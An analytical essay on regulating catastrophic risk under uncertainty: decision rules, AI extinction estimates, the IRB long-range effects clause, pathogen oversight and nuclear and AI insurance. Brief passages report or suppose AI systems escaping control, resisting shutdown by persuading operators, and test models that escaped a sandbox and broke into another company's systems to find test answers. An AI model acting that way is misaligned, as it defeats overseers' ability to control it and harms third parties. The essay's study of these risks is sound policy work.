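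This is Sunstein's most damaging objection, because regulators can almost always describe a catastrophe that could result from regulating. A country that restricts AI might lose a war to one that does not, or a less careful developer might build the dangerous system first. A defender of maximin has to dismiss such scenarios as not credible before applying the rule.

We can still use expected value with the extra column, but we need another unknown number, the probability *q* of the preventable catastrophe. If we again set aside the moderate case, restriction is better only when *p* is greater than about 0.8% plus 1.01 × *q*. In practice, the regulator has to decide which catastrophe is more likely. That is sometimes easier than estimating either probability, though people disagree about this too for AI.

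Treating every outcome as equally likely, which is called the principle of insufficient reason, does not help, because the result depends on how many columns the table has. In the first table, the totals are −995 for permitting and −18 for restricting, so restricting is better. With the extra column, they are −985 and −1,018, so permitting is better. Sunstein calls the method essentially arbitrary.

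Buying an option does better. Suppose a year of testing costs $1 billion and reveals which column is true, and the regulator then chooses correctly. The results are 9, −1, −21 and 9. Testing first has by far the best worst case, and it gives up only $1 billion of the possible gain. This assumes that the tests reveal the danger and that the results come before the pandemic starts or the rival developer goes ahead. Both assumptions may be false for AI.

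### Scenarios or numbers

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House body that reviews major regulations, gives American regulators guidance on these problems in Circular A-4, which Sunstein calls the economic constitution of the United States. The 2003 version says an agency short of data might consider deferring its decision until further study, but notes that delay also has costs. For rules with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, it calls for a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainties. Where scientific uncertainty is too great for that, the agency may present several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

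Daniel Farber, an environmental law scholar at Berkeley, has argued that regulators should make more use of scenarios of this kind. They would describe several different futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them, as testing does in the example above. In *Uncertainty* (2011) Farber also drew on economists' work on unknown probabilities for a softer version of maximin. It scores each option by a weighted mix of its worst and best outcomes:

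score = *α* × worst + (1 − *α*) × best

When *α* is 1, the rule is maximin, and when *α* is 0, the regulator considers only the best outcome of each option. A cautious regulator picks a high *α*, so everyone can see how cautious it is.

On the first table, restriction scores better whenever *α* is above about 0.8%, the same figure as before, because only two outcomes remain in the sum and *α* simply replaces the probability of catastrophe. Farber's weight expresses an attitude rather than a belief, so a regulator can defend it politically without claiming to know the odds. But the calculation is the same either way, and an opponent may fairly ask why the agency is acting as though disaster had a 30% chance. On the second table, both options have the same worst outcome, so permission wins at any *α* below 1. As with maximin, the result depends on which scenarios the agency admits.

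There are good reasons to put numbers on extreme risks anyway. Sunstein thinks that Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can often give a range or attach probabilities to several competing estimates. Critics can also challenge a published number, whereas an agency can use a vivid scenario to hide a bad guess. Numbers do not necessarily favour inaction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion precaution would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of that loss by at least 1 in 3.4 million. Officials who refuse to quantify extinction may in effect give it zero weight in an analysis that puts a monetary value on everything else.

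Nobody can tell whether a precaution lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3 million or 1 in 3 billion. An analyst could put almost any figure into the calculation without anyone noticing, and because the stakes are so large, that figure would decide the result. Analysts can at least make the missing judgement visible by calculating how large a reduction the precaution would need to break even, and then asking whether anyone can defend a lower figure.

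The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. In an executive order of 31 January 2025, President Trump told the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the earlier version. The 2003 version discounts future costs at 3% and 7% a year, while the revision used 2%. A $1 trillion loss fifty years from now counts as about $370 billion today at 2%, $230 billion at 3% and only $34 billion at 7%. An agency's choice of discount rate can thus shrink the estimated cost of a distant catastrophe by a factor of ten, whatever its probability.

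### Do extinction estimates belong in policy?

In 2024 the same disagreement arose over AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson (2024) replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators have often acted without precise numbers, for example on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification.

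According to Tokson, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They add that extinction caused by advanced AI is so unlike anything in the past that there is no historical basis for an estimate.

Tokson answers that the principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. The ban on virginiamycin is a good example. The members of the EU's scientific committee were reasonable people, and they did not accept that the drug was an immediate danger, so under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle Pfizer should have won. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that result, or say that the principle is meant for heavier restrictions than a ban on one feed additive. The second answer would be more plausible, but it would make their principle a matter of degree instead of a threshold.

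Tokson breaks human extinction from AI into three steps, and one can estimate a probability for each and multiply them: developers build AI far more capable than people, the AI does not share human goals, and it wipes out humans after displacing them. Each step has partial precedents. Machines have already surpassed people at chess and at parts of aerial combat. One AI system told to sort data quickly deleted all of it, and companies and officials often fail to serve the people they are supposed to serve. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

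This shows that the estimates have some basis, but it does not make them precise. If reasonable people put the probability of each of the three steps, given the ones before it, anywhere from 5% to 50%, the product ranges from about 0.01% to 12.5%. That is a thousandfold range, and it extends both above and below the 0.8% line in the payoff table. AI progress since 2024 has removed some of the doubt about whether very capable systems will arrive, but much less of the doubt about the other two steps. The choice of precedents is also a matter of judgement. Someone who gives more weight to the dodo's extinction will reach a higher figure than someone who thinks first of the many dangerous machines that people have kept under control.

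Tokson also relies on a survey in which, by this account, a majority of AI experts gave extinction or something equally bad a chance of at least 10%. That may overstate the share, since in a large survey of AI researchers published in January 2024, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Even a clear majority would be weaker evidence than it might seem. As Sunstein recounts, Keynes listed trust in majority opinion among the habits people rely on when they know very little about the future, and thought it liable to collapse. Still, the survey is good evidence that the danger is more than one person's conjecture, which is closer to what a test like *Pfizer*'s would require.

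Tokson then recommends maximin whenever a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe and regulation would reduce that risk. But judging whether a risk is nontrivial requires some estimate of its probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Tokson accepts that regulation might be wrong if its uncertain costs outweighed the uncertain harms, but says little about what to do if the worst case under regulation is also catastrophic.

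Narayanan and Kapoor took up that point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that trying to keep advanced AI in few hands could increase the danger by concentrating power and leaving society with fewer ways to recover from failures. They preferred policies that build resilience, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, because these help whether or not the extreme forecasts are right. This is close to Farber's search for a policy that works in every scenario. The two sides' biggest substantive disagreement is about resilience. It helps a society survive a disaster and recover, but an AI system that escaped control for good might leave nobody able to do so.

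Sunstein shares some of the doubt about the numbers, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between a 10% and a 60% chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. Sunstein still considers strong protective measures reasonable where genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

Tokson used a worst-case argument to support a much milder measure than such an argument suggests. California's SB 1047 would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models, but the governor vetoed it thirteen days after Tokson's article appeared. A rule that costs a developer a small share of its budget can be justified without maximin or a 10% chance of extinction. On the figures in the first payoff table, it would be enough to think that the danger might be real and that the precaution would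 help. A ban on training more capable models would give up far more, so anyone arguing for one has to consider how likely the catastrophe is.

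## The "long-range effects" clause: what research ethics review may not consider

In *Pfizer*, the court let European officials act on a danger that scientists suspected but had not proved. Federal rules give American research ethics boards nearly the opposite instruction, which is to leave one class of harm out of their decisions however strong the evidence for it.

An institutional review board is a committee, usually at the university or hospital where the research takes place, that reviews studies on people before they start. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse permission. It checks that participants will give informed consent and that the risks to them are no greater than necessary. It must also find those risks reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

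This last requirement comes from 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), part of the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. Under the same paragraph, a board assessing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as "the possible effects of the research on public policy". The clause is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

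Suppose a university pays 200 volunteers to argue with an AI chatbot so that researchers can learn which training method makes it most persuasive. The ethics board would ask whether the experience might upset or mislead the volunteers and whether their answers would stay private. It could count the value of understanding persuasion in the study's favour. But under the clause, it should ignore the chance that someone will later use the method to build a system that can talk its operators out of shutting it down, however much harm that could cause.

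### Why the rule's drafters excluded distant effects

Research ethics rules grew out of abuses of individual people, such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission on research ethics. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's report on review boards in *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The commission thought researchers should not be the sole judges of their own studies, because they want knowledge as well as the welfare of their subjects. It recommended local boards of at least five people, between a third and two thirds of them scientists.

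The exclusion of distant effects began in the commission's commentary, and the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* shows how it was then narrowed. A draft rule of August 1979 would have required boards to ignore all "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The final rule of January 1981 added "long-range" and the example about public policy. Boards can presumably now consider an immediate effect of applying the results, but the rule does not specify when an effect becomes "long-range".

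Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) write in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* that the clause's stated purpose was to keep fears about distant effects from blocking beneficial research. They suggest it might also keep large benefits to society from outweighing injuries to participants. The wording fits that second purpose badly, since it excludes only distant risks and still lets boards count the importance of the knowledge the research may produce.

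Social scientists also attacked the 1979 draft over academic freedom, as Schrag (2009) describes in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, had turned against review boards four years earlier, when MIT's board told a colleague not to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law, for fear that someone might use the interviews against them. Pool considered the new draft an attack on free speech. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board, accepted that interviews could hurt people but called most of that harm "the necessary price for a free society".

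Pool and Pattullo were arguing about harm to the people interviewed, and wanted boards to leave most interview research alone. Their objection would be even stronger against a board that stopped a study because of what legislators might do with the results.

Boards also lack the expertise to forecast long-range effects. The commission wanted members who could analyse the risks of the studies their board usually reviewed. Someone who can judge whether a drug dose is safe has no special ability to predict how governments or companies will use a discovery twenty years later.

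### Direct and remote harm

The clause does not stop boards from considering harm to people other than participants. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, gives the example of the Tuskegee study. From 1975 the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because of the study. SACHRP found nothing in the rules that forbids boards to consider risks to non-participants, and recommended that they do so within limits.

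The most important limit is "causal proximity", meaning how directly and immediately the research causes the harm. SACHRP's examples show where it would draw the line.

| Study | Harm a board may consider | Harm too remote to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing a volunteer to an infection | A relative catches it | The relative reacts badly to an unapproved use of a drug to treat it |
| Aggression in the brothers of young offenders | Stigma for their families | New policies force such families into boot-camp programmes |
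| A cluster of adolescent suicides | Publication exposes grieving families | Insurers refuse them life insurance |

SACHRP treats probability as separate from remoteness, so a harm can be very likely and still too remote to consider. This is close to the Third Circuit's reasoning about terrorism and nuclear licences. The approach is sensible enough when a doctor, a legislature or an insurer makes the later decision and can still reverse it, but it is harder to defend for a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.

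The clause also covers only harm from *applying* what researchers learn. The board could consider beforehand the risk that the persuasive chatbot would talk a volunteer into attacking somebody during the study, because that would be a direct harm. It could also consider the risk that an AI system would escape control during an experiment on volunteers, although few boards would have a member able to judge that risk.

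Australia's national guidelines address one such danger more explicitly. Committees that review transplants of animal organs into people must consider how much is unknown about the risks, including the "potential for catastrophic harm" if an animal infection spread to humans. They do not need to know the probability of that harm to consider it.

### Why AI training rarely reaches a board

Deleting the clause would do little about loss of control, because training an AI model seldom counts as research on human subjects. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom a researcher interacts with to obtain information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Collecting text from public websites usually involves neither. As Rothstein and colleagues explain, the federal rules also apply only to research that has federal funding or supports an application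 to the Food and Drug Administration. A company that trains a model with its own money normally doesn't need a review board's approval.

Elisa Hurley, then head of the research ethics association PRIM&R, adds another reason in its *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. The worst harms fall on people who encounter the finished system, while the people whose data went into it face fairly low risks. In one of her examples, hospitals used an algorithm that estimated patients' medical needs from past spending on their care. Because less had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated their needs and they received worse care. A board asked to approve the algorithm's development would have looked mainly at the privacy of the patients whose data was used.

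Even an AI study that qualified for review would probably get little scrutiny. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP expected most such studies to count as minimal risk, which allows a faster review and often a waiver of consent. It also thought most boards would read the long-range effects clause as barring them from protecting groups against biased profiling. It concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting people.

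### What other countries allow

In *Science*, Rothstein and colleagues compared the rules for biomedical research in 22 countries. They asked whether the rules require, allow or forbid ethics committees to consider a study's implications for society, such as effects on public health, and its implications after the research ends.

| Implications | Required | Expressly permitted | Permitted because no rule forbids it | Prohibited |
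|---|---|---|---|---|
| For society | 8 countries | 3 | 10 | 1 (United States) |
| After the research ends | 3 countries | 3 | 15 | 1 (United States) |

Canada, China and the United Kingdom are among the countries that require research ethics committees to consider effects on society. Argentina, Germany and Mexico require them to consider longer-term effects, and only Mexico requires both.

The lead researchers sent standard questions, with sample answers for the United States, to legal and ethics scholars in each country, who became co-authors. All the answers were in by early 2024. The results therefore rest on the judgement of one or a few experts per country, and the article's supplement warns that others might read the same laws differently. Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, the article cites South Korea's rule on board membership as a requirement to consider society, but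 the table lists the country as only permitting boards to do so.

The entry for the United States is also a little too strict, because SACHRP reads the clause as letting boards consider some direct harms to society, such as stigma for a community.

Committees that may consider social implications do not always do so. They commonly do in Israel, the Netherlands and Qatar, but not in France, although none of the four has an explicit rule. In most countries nobody knows how often committees consider them, or whether doing so has ever changed a study. The comparison shows that the American clause is unusual as a written rule, but it gives no evidence that other countries' committees are better at stopping dangerous research.

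### Should boards judge downstream harm?

The strongest argument for changing the American rule is that it treats benefits and harms differently. A board may approve a risky study partly because the knowledge could help millions of people, but it is not allowed to count the harm that the same knowledge could do to millions of others. SACHRP objected that this imbalance favors AI research, because the most important harms of that research fall on groups.

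A reader who commented on the second part of Hurley's article suggested a way around the clause. Boards must already assess the importance of the knowledge a study is expected to produce, and the reader argued that this importance may be negative if the study would foreseeably lead to people being hurt. This reading would make the clause almost meaningless, because a board could relabel any distant risk as a reduced benefit.

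Hurley replied to the argument from academic freedom in PRIM&R's second article by arguing that taxpayers fund much research on the understanding that it serves the public, so asking scientists to think about the consequences is compatible with their freedom. That is a persuasive defense of asking, but a board can also refuse permission. The same reader recalled a meeting that made clear that some board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. Other boards might object to research that undermined gun control, and a scientist's freedom would then depend on the politics of a local committee.

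Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, oppose a wider remit on practical grounds. Boards are overworked and undertrained, some members do not know the existing rules well, and there is still no strong evidence that review protects participants. Consent would not solve the problem either. Someone who refuses to join a genetic study because it might stigmatise their ethnic group remains exposed if other members take part.

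They want researchers to take the main responsibility, and universities to reward those who do. That may work for harms that a conscientious scientist would want to know about and could easily fix. It is a weak safeguard when the only adequate response is to abandon the project, because the conflict of interest that led the commission to recommend independent boards is strongest then.

In the *Science* comparison, almost all the experts thought that somebody should assess these wider effects. Experts from 13 of the 22 countries thought existing committees were the right bodies to do it. Experts from six countries, including the United States, disagreed, and those from the other three were unsure.

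### Stanford's condition for grant money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review avoids the clause by working separately from the institutional review board. It began with the university's AI grants. Applicants write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or suggest further precautions. The university releases the grant only after the researchers complete the process.

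In 2021 Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who had created the review, reported on its first year, which covered 41 proposals. All the researchers they surveyed who had been through the review said they would submit future projects to it, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. Because the sample was small, the true share influenced could plausibly have been anywhere from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also describing their own conduct to the people who ran the scheme, so the figures are better evidence that they tolerated the review than that it prevented harm.

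The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, unrepresentative data, and dual use, meaning that others could use the work to cause harm. Dual use could include catastrophic harm, but loss of control was not among the most common concerns. The review's design does not exclude loss of control, and a panel could ask about it without an estimate of its probability, as long as someone on the panel thought of it.

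The review was still operating in February 2025, according to Waeiss and colleagues, two of whom had helped create it. They worried that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take too much of their colleagues' time or turn the process into a checklist. The European Research Council runs a similar process. For ethically complex projects, it writes the promised precautions into the grant contract, which makes them easier to enforce.

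Neither scheme can constrain a company that pays for its own research. Frontier developers do not need Stanford's grants, though recent AI laws require some of them to report on their own risks.

### Pathogens: rules based on the hazard

Hurley described oversight of dual-use biology as a notable exception to the usual tolerance of downstream risk. This oversight is also better suited to catastrophic harms, because it starts from the danger of the experiment and applies whether or not the research has human subjects.

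In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy for federally funded research on dangerous pathogens, which was to take effect a year later. Its stricter category covered work that could create or enhance a pathogen able to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Researchers would assess their own projects, and then their institution would review the risks and benefits. Projects in the stricter category would also need review by the federal department funding them.

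The policy applied to results that experts could "reasonably" anticipate, which it defined as those with a non-trivial likelihood. It excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. This threshold still depends on probability, but it is the probability that an experiment will produce a certain kind of pathogen, which virologists can often make an informed judgement about. The review can begin without an estimate of the chance that the pathogen will leak and cause a pandemic.

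On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, at least until the new policy was ready. The order ended such funding in countries of concern such as China. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

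The order's definition covered research that could have "significant societal consequences", which is almost the opposite of the instruction to ethics boards. But a clear definition matters more for a suspension than for a review. A scientist unsure whether a project needs review can submit it and wait for an answer, while one unsure whether the government has suspended it may have to stop work.

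### The warning against mirror bacteria

Scientists can also act before any rule applies. In December 2024, 38 of them published an article in *Science* warning against the creation of mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the group thought doing so would take at least a decade.

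They feared that immune systems would largely fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. A technical report of about 300 pages set out each step. The group gave no probability for the whole disaster but said they could not rule it out. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe, and they asked funders not to support the work.

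No institutional review board would have considered this danger, since building a bacterium involves no human subjects. In court, the warning would have done much better than the German woman's complaint about the collider, because it explained how the harm would occur and some of its authors had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that work. Scientists discussed the danger further at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025.

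The warning about mirror bacteria placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make them, as the Wingspread statement had recommended for all hazardous activities. This was relatively easy to accept because little depended on mirror bacteria, and no company had a product to lose. The group did not ask laboratories to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, so most of the expected benefits remained available. An equivalent warning about advanced AI would ask developers to give up systems they have already spent billions of dollars preparing to build, and the lack of a probability estimate would be much harder to overlook.

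## Nuclear and AI insurance: covering losses that cannot be priced

Insurers decline to cover catastrophic harms because they cannot set a premium they trust. They are under no rule like the Common Rule, which requires ethics boards to ignore distant effects. The United States dealt with this insurance problem for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, without first working out how likely they were. Several writers now want something similar for AI.

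### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Catastrophic risks have the most trouble meeting three of them. Insurers want a history of losses, so that they can estimate how frequent and how large claims will be. They want losses to be independent, so that a claim from one customer does not mean claims from all the others. They also want a limit on the largest possible loss, because their own funds are limited.

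Suppose 10,000 firms each face a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. On average, 100 firms will have a loss each year, so the expected annual total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of losses has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total will fall between $80 million and $120 million in roughly 19 years out of 20.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms rely on the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit them all at once. Each firm still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the expected total is still $100 million. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims anything, and in the other year the insurer owes $10 billion.

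| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Most years | $80 million to $120 million | Nothing |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 999 years out of 1,000 | About $135 million | $10 billion |

The shared flaw makes cover far more expensive, even though everyone knows the probability. If investors want 5% a year for keeping their money at risk, an insurer could charge each firm about $10,200 when losses are independent, but would have to charge about $60,000 when firms share the flaw. Few firms would pay $60,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

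The insurer would also learn much less from experience. With independent losses, it would see about 100 claims in its first year, enough to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. With a shared flaw, the chance of ten years without a claim would be 90% if the yearly risk was 1%, and 60% if it was 5%. The insurer could collect premiums for a decade without finding out that they were far too low.

The AI market resembles the second case more than insurers would like. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. (Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance. The co-authors include employees of other insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.)

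### Insuring reactors without a probability

In 1957 commercial nuclear power had almost no loss history and no obvious maximum loss. That March the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated in a study, WASH-740, that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts' estimates of the chance of a major accident ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year.

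The Price-Anderson Act, which became law that September, avoided this disagreement by limiting what anyone could have to pay. Under the original arrangement, described in a 2021 Nuclear Regulatory Commission report to Congress, reactor owners bought all the liability insurance then available, which was $60 million, and the federal government promised another $500 million. The act capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Insurers did not have to agree on the chance of a meltdown because they had decided in advance how much they could bear to lose. The cap was only 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case.

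Congress later replaced most of the federal indemnity with money from the industry. Under amendments passed in 1975, every owner of a large reactor must help pay if an accident at any plant exhausts that plant's own insurance. When the regulator licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982, the combined coverage from a plant's insurance and the owners' contributions passed $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large operating reactors effectively ended.

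The current amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The first layer rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

| Layer | 1957 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Payments from all reactor owners after an accident | None | $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion from 95 reactors |
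| Federal indemnity for large reactors | $500 million | Effectively none |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion, including a 5% surcharge |

Owners would pay their shares at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying the full sum would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. For large reactors, the government now mostly requires the industry to insure itself and limits the industry's liability, although people often describe Price-Anderson as a federal guarantee.

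In return for the cap, reactor owners must take on the liability of everyone involved and, after a severe release, waive most of their legal defences, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That was well within the $140 million of private cover then available, and no American accident has needed the second layer.

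The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If insurers spent all of it on claims for the full $500 million, they could pay one such claim per site about every 450 years. Premiums must also cover smaller claims, inspections and a return to investors, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of an accident. The premium is closer to a price that both sides can accept, as the Lloyd's rates on the 1912 election were.

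The second layer also gave each owner a financial stake in the safety of every other plant. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute once took ignored warnings to a utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

### Is the cap a subsidy?

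Critics of Price-Anderson say its liability cap spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its worst accidents and so distorts the energy market. Supporters answer that the act gives victims an assured source of compensation, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay them later or not at all, and that taxpayers have paid very little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the public cost "negligible".

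The reply about cost is weaker than it looks because it covers only what the government has paid so far. A cap can be worth a great deal to a company even in years without an accident, just as free fire insurance is worth something to a homeowner whose house does not burn. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

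Calculating the subsidy would require the probability of a severe accident, which the act was designed to do without. Suppose an accident at one reactor could cause $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion of it above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year, the cap saves the reactor's owner $8.4 million a year in expected losses. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the cap saves $8,400. The first figure is several times the insurance premium, while the second would hardly affect a decision to build a plant.

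Supporters of a cap have a better argument, which is that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. Without a cap, a utility that caused $100 billion of damage would still pay only what it owned. Trout argues that a company can therefore have more at stake under compulsory insurance and a cap well above its own resources than under unlimited liability.

### Terrorism after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most American insurers covered terrorism without charging separately for it. Afterwards they began to exclude it, which halted large construction projects because lenders required the cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back without anyone first having to estimate the chance of another attack. It committed the government to sharing insurers' losses from attacks that the Treasury secretary certified as terrorism.

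The terrorism programme requires less of the industry than Price-Anderson does. Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. The programme would not normally help after an AI accident. It can apply to a cyberattack, but only if the government certifies the attack as terrorism.

### Insurers remove AI from ordinary policies

Insurers are now excluding AI from coverage, as they did terrorism, though no catastrophe has forced them to. Since 1 January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Businesses buy these policies in case they injure someone or damage property. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which is broad enough to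 include most AI agents.

The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a wider exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it would let Berkley refuse a claim because the person suing had mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury.

More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from coverage. Regulators have approved more than 80% of these requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS that takes the figure from the news site The Information. An approved exclusion is not necessarily in use, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions aimed at AI agents.

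Ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but Price-Anderson put other cover in their place. Nothing comparable stands behind the AI exclusions.

Trout and colleagues report that policies that never mention AI held over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Neither the insurer nor the policyholder knows what such a policy is worth until a court decides a claim. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Coverage under many cyber policies depends on how they define "user", and a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what an escaped agent does.

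### What specialist insurers sell

A few specialists sell insurance specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has backed developers' guarantees of their systems' accuracy, and it pays if a system falls short of an agreed standard. Armilla, which sells on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from false answers and other model errors up to $25 million. AIUC covers AI agents up to $50 million and requires customers to pass an audit with quarterly tests.

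These limits would easily cover the losses in the earlier example of a runaway agent that engineers stop, but they are far smaller than a developer's possible liabilities. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright dispute.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They pointed out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expected a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about chatbots that give bad advice, since those produce many separate claims of moderate size. But a larger specialist market would not make it easier to insure a failure that hits every customer at once.

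### Where loss of control falls

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, first dated 6 May 2026) is the most detailed survey of this market. It pairs 55 classes of AI threat, mostly from catalogues that security engineers use, with 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled disagreements by discussion. Language models helped to find sources.

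| Position | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | Not counted |

Leung and colleagues treat the 52.7% figure as an upper bound because they worked mainly from public descriptions and counted a threat as covered if a product's marketing named it, without seeing the contracts. The figure therefore does not mean that insurers would pay about half of all AI claims. In a companion study, they compared the threats with 3,054 reported incidents and found that whether a threat was covered had little to do with how often it caused incidents. Seven products covered the gradual decline in a model's accuracy, which accounted for no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

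Of the 55 classes, the closest to loss of control is "rogue agents", which five products expressly cover, three exclude and two leave unclear. An insurer that covers rogue agents could truthfully say that it covers an agent that escapes its operator's control, but it would pay only up to the policy limit. If that limit were $50 million, it would owe the same amount whether the agent did $50 million of damage or killed a million people.

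Courts and regulators usually exclude a catastrophe because of the kind of harm involved or because the evidence for it is weak. An insurer can cover that kind of harm and still exclude the catastrophe by limiting how much it pays. If the loss is *L* and the policy limit is *M*, the insurer pays the smaller of the two, so any loss above *M* does not affect the premium.

Another of the 55 classes is dependence on a few widely used models. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when one of these models fails. They judged that such a failure breaks the conditions that losses be independent and have a bounded maximum, and that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover it. A permanent loss of control would break the same conditions, and insurers would have no loss history for it.

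Trout and colleagues, writing from inside the industry, reach a similar conclusion. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and virtually none for costlier ones, in which they include loss of control.

### Compulsory cover

Trout's 2024 proposal adapts the nuclear model. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable to the victims. The developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance to cover it.

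Like the insurance requirement Weil proposes, this would charge even developers who underestimate the danger. Insurers could not rely on past claims, so they would also have reason to inspect developers and pay for safety research. Trout expects them to do this better than insurers have elsewhere, because they would have to pool their money and so would not compete by relaxing their requirements.

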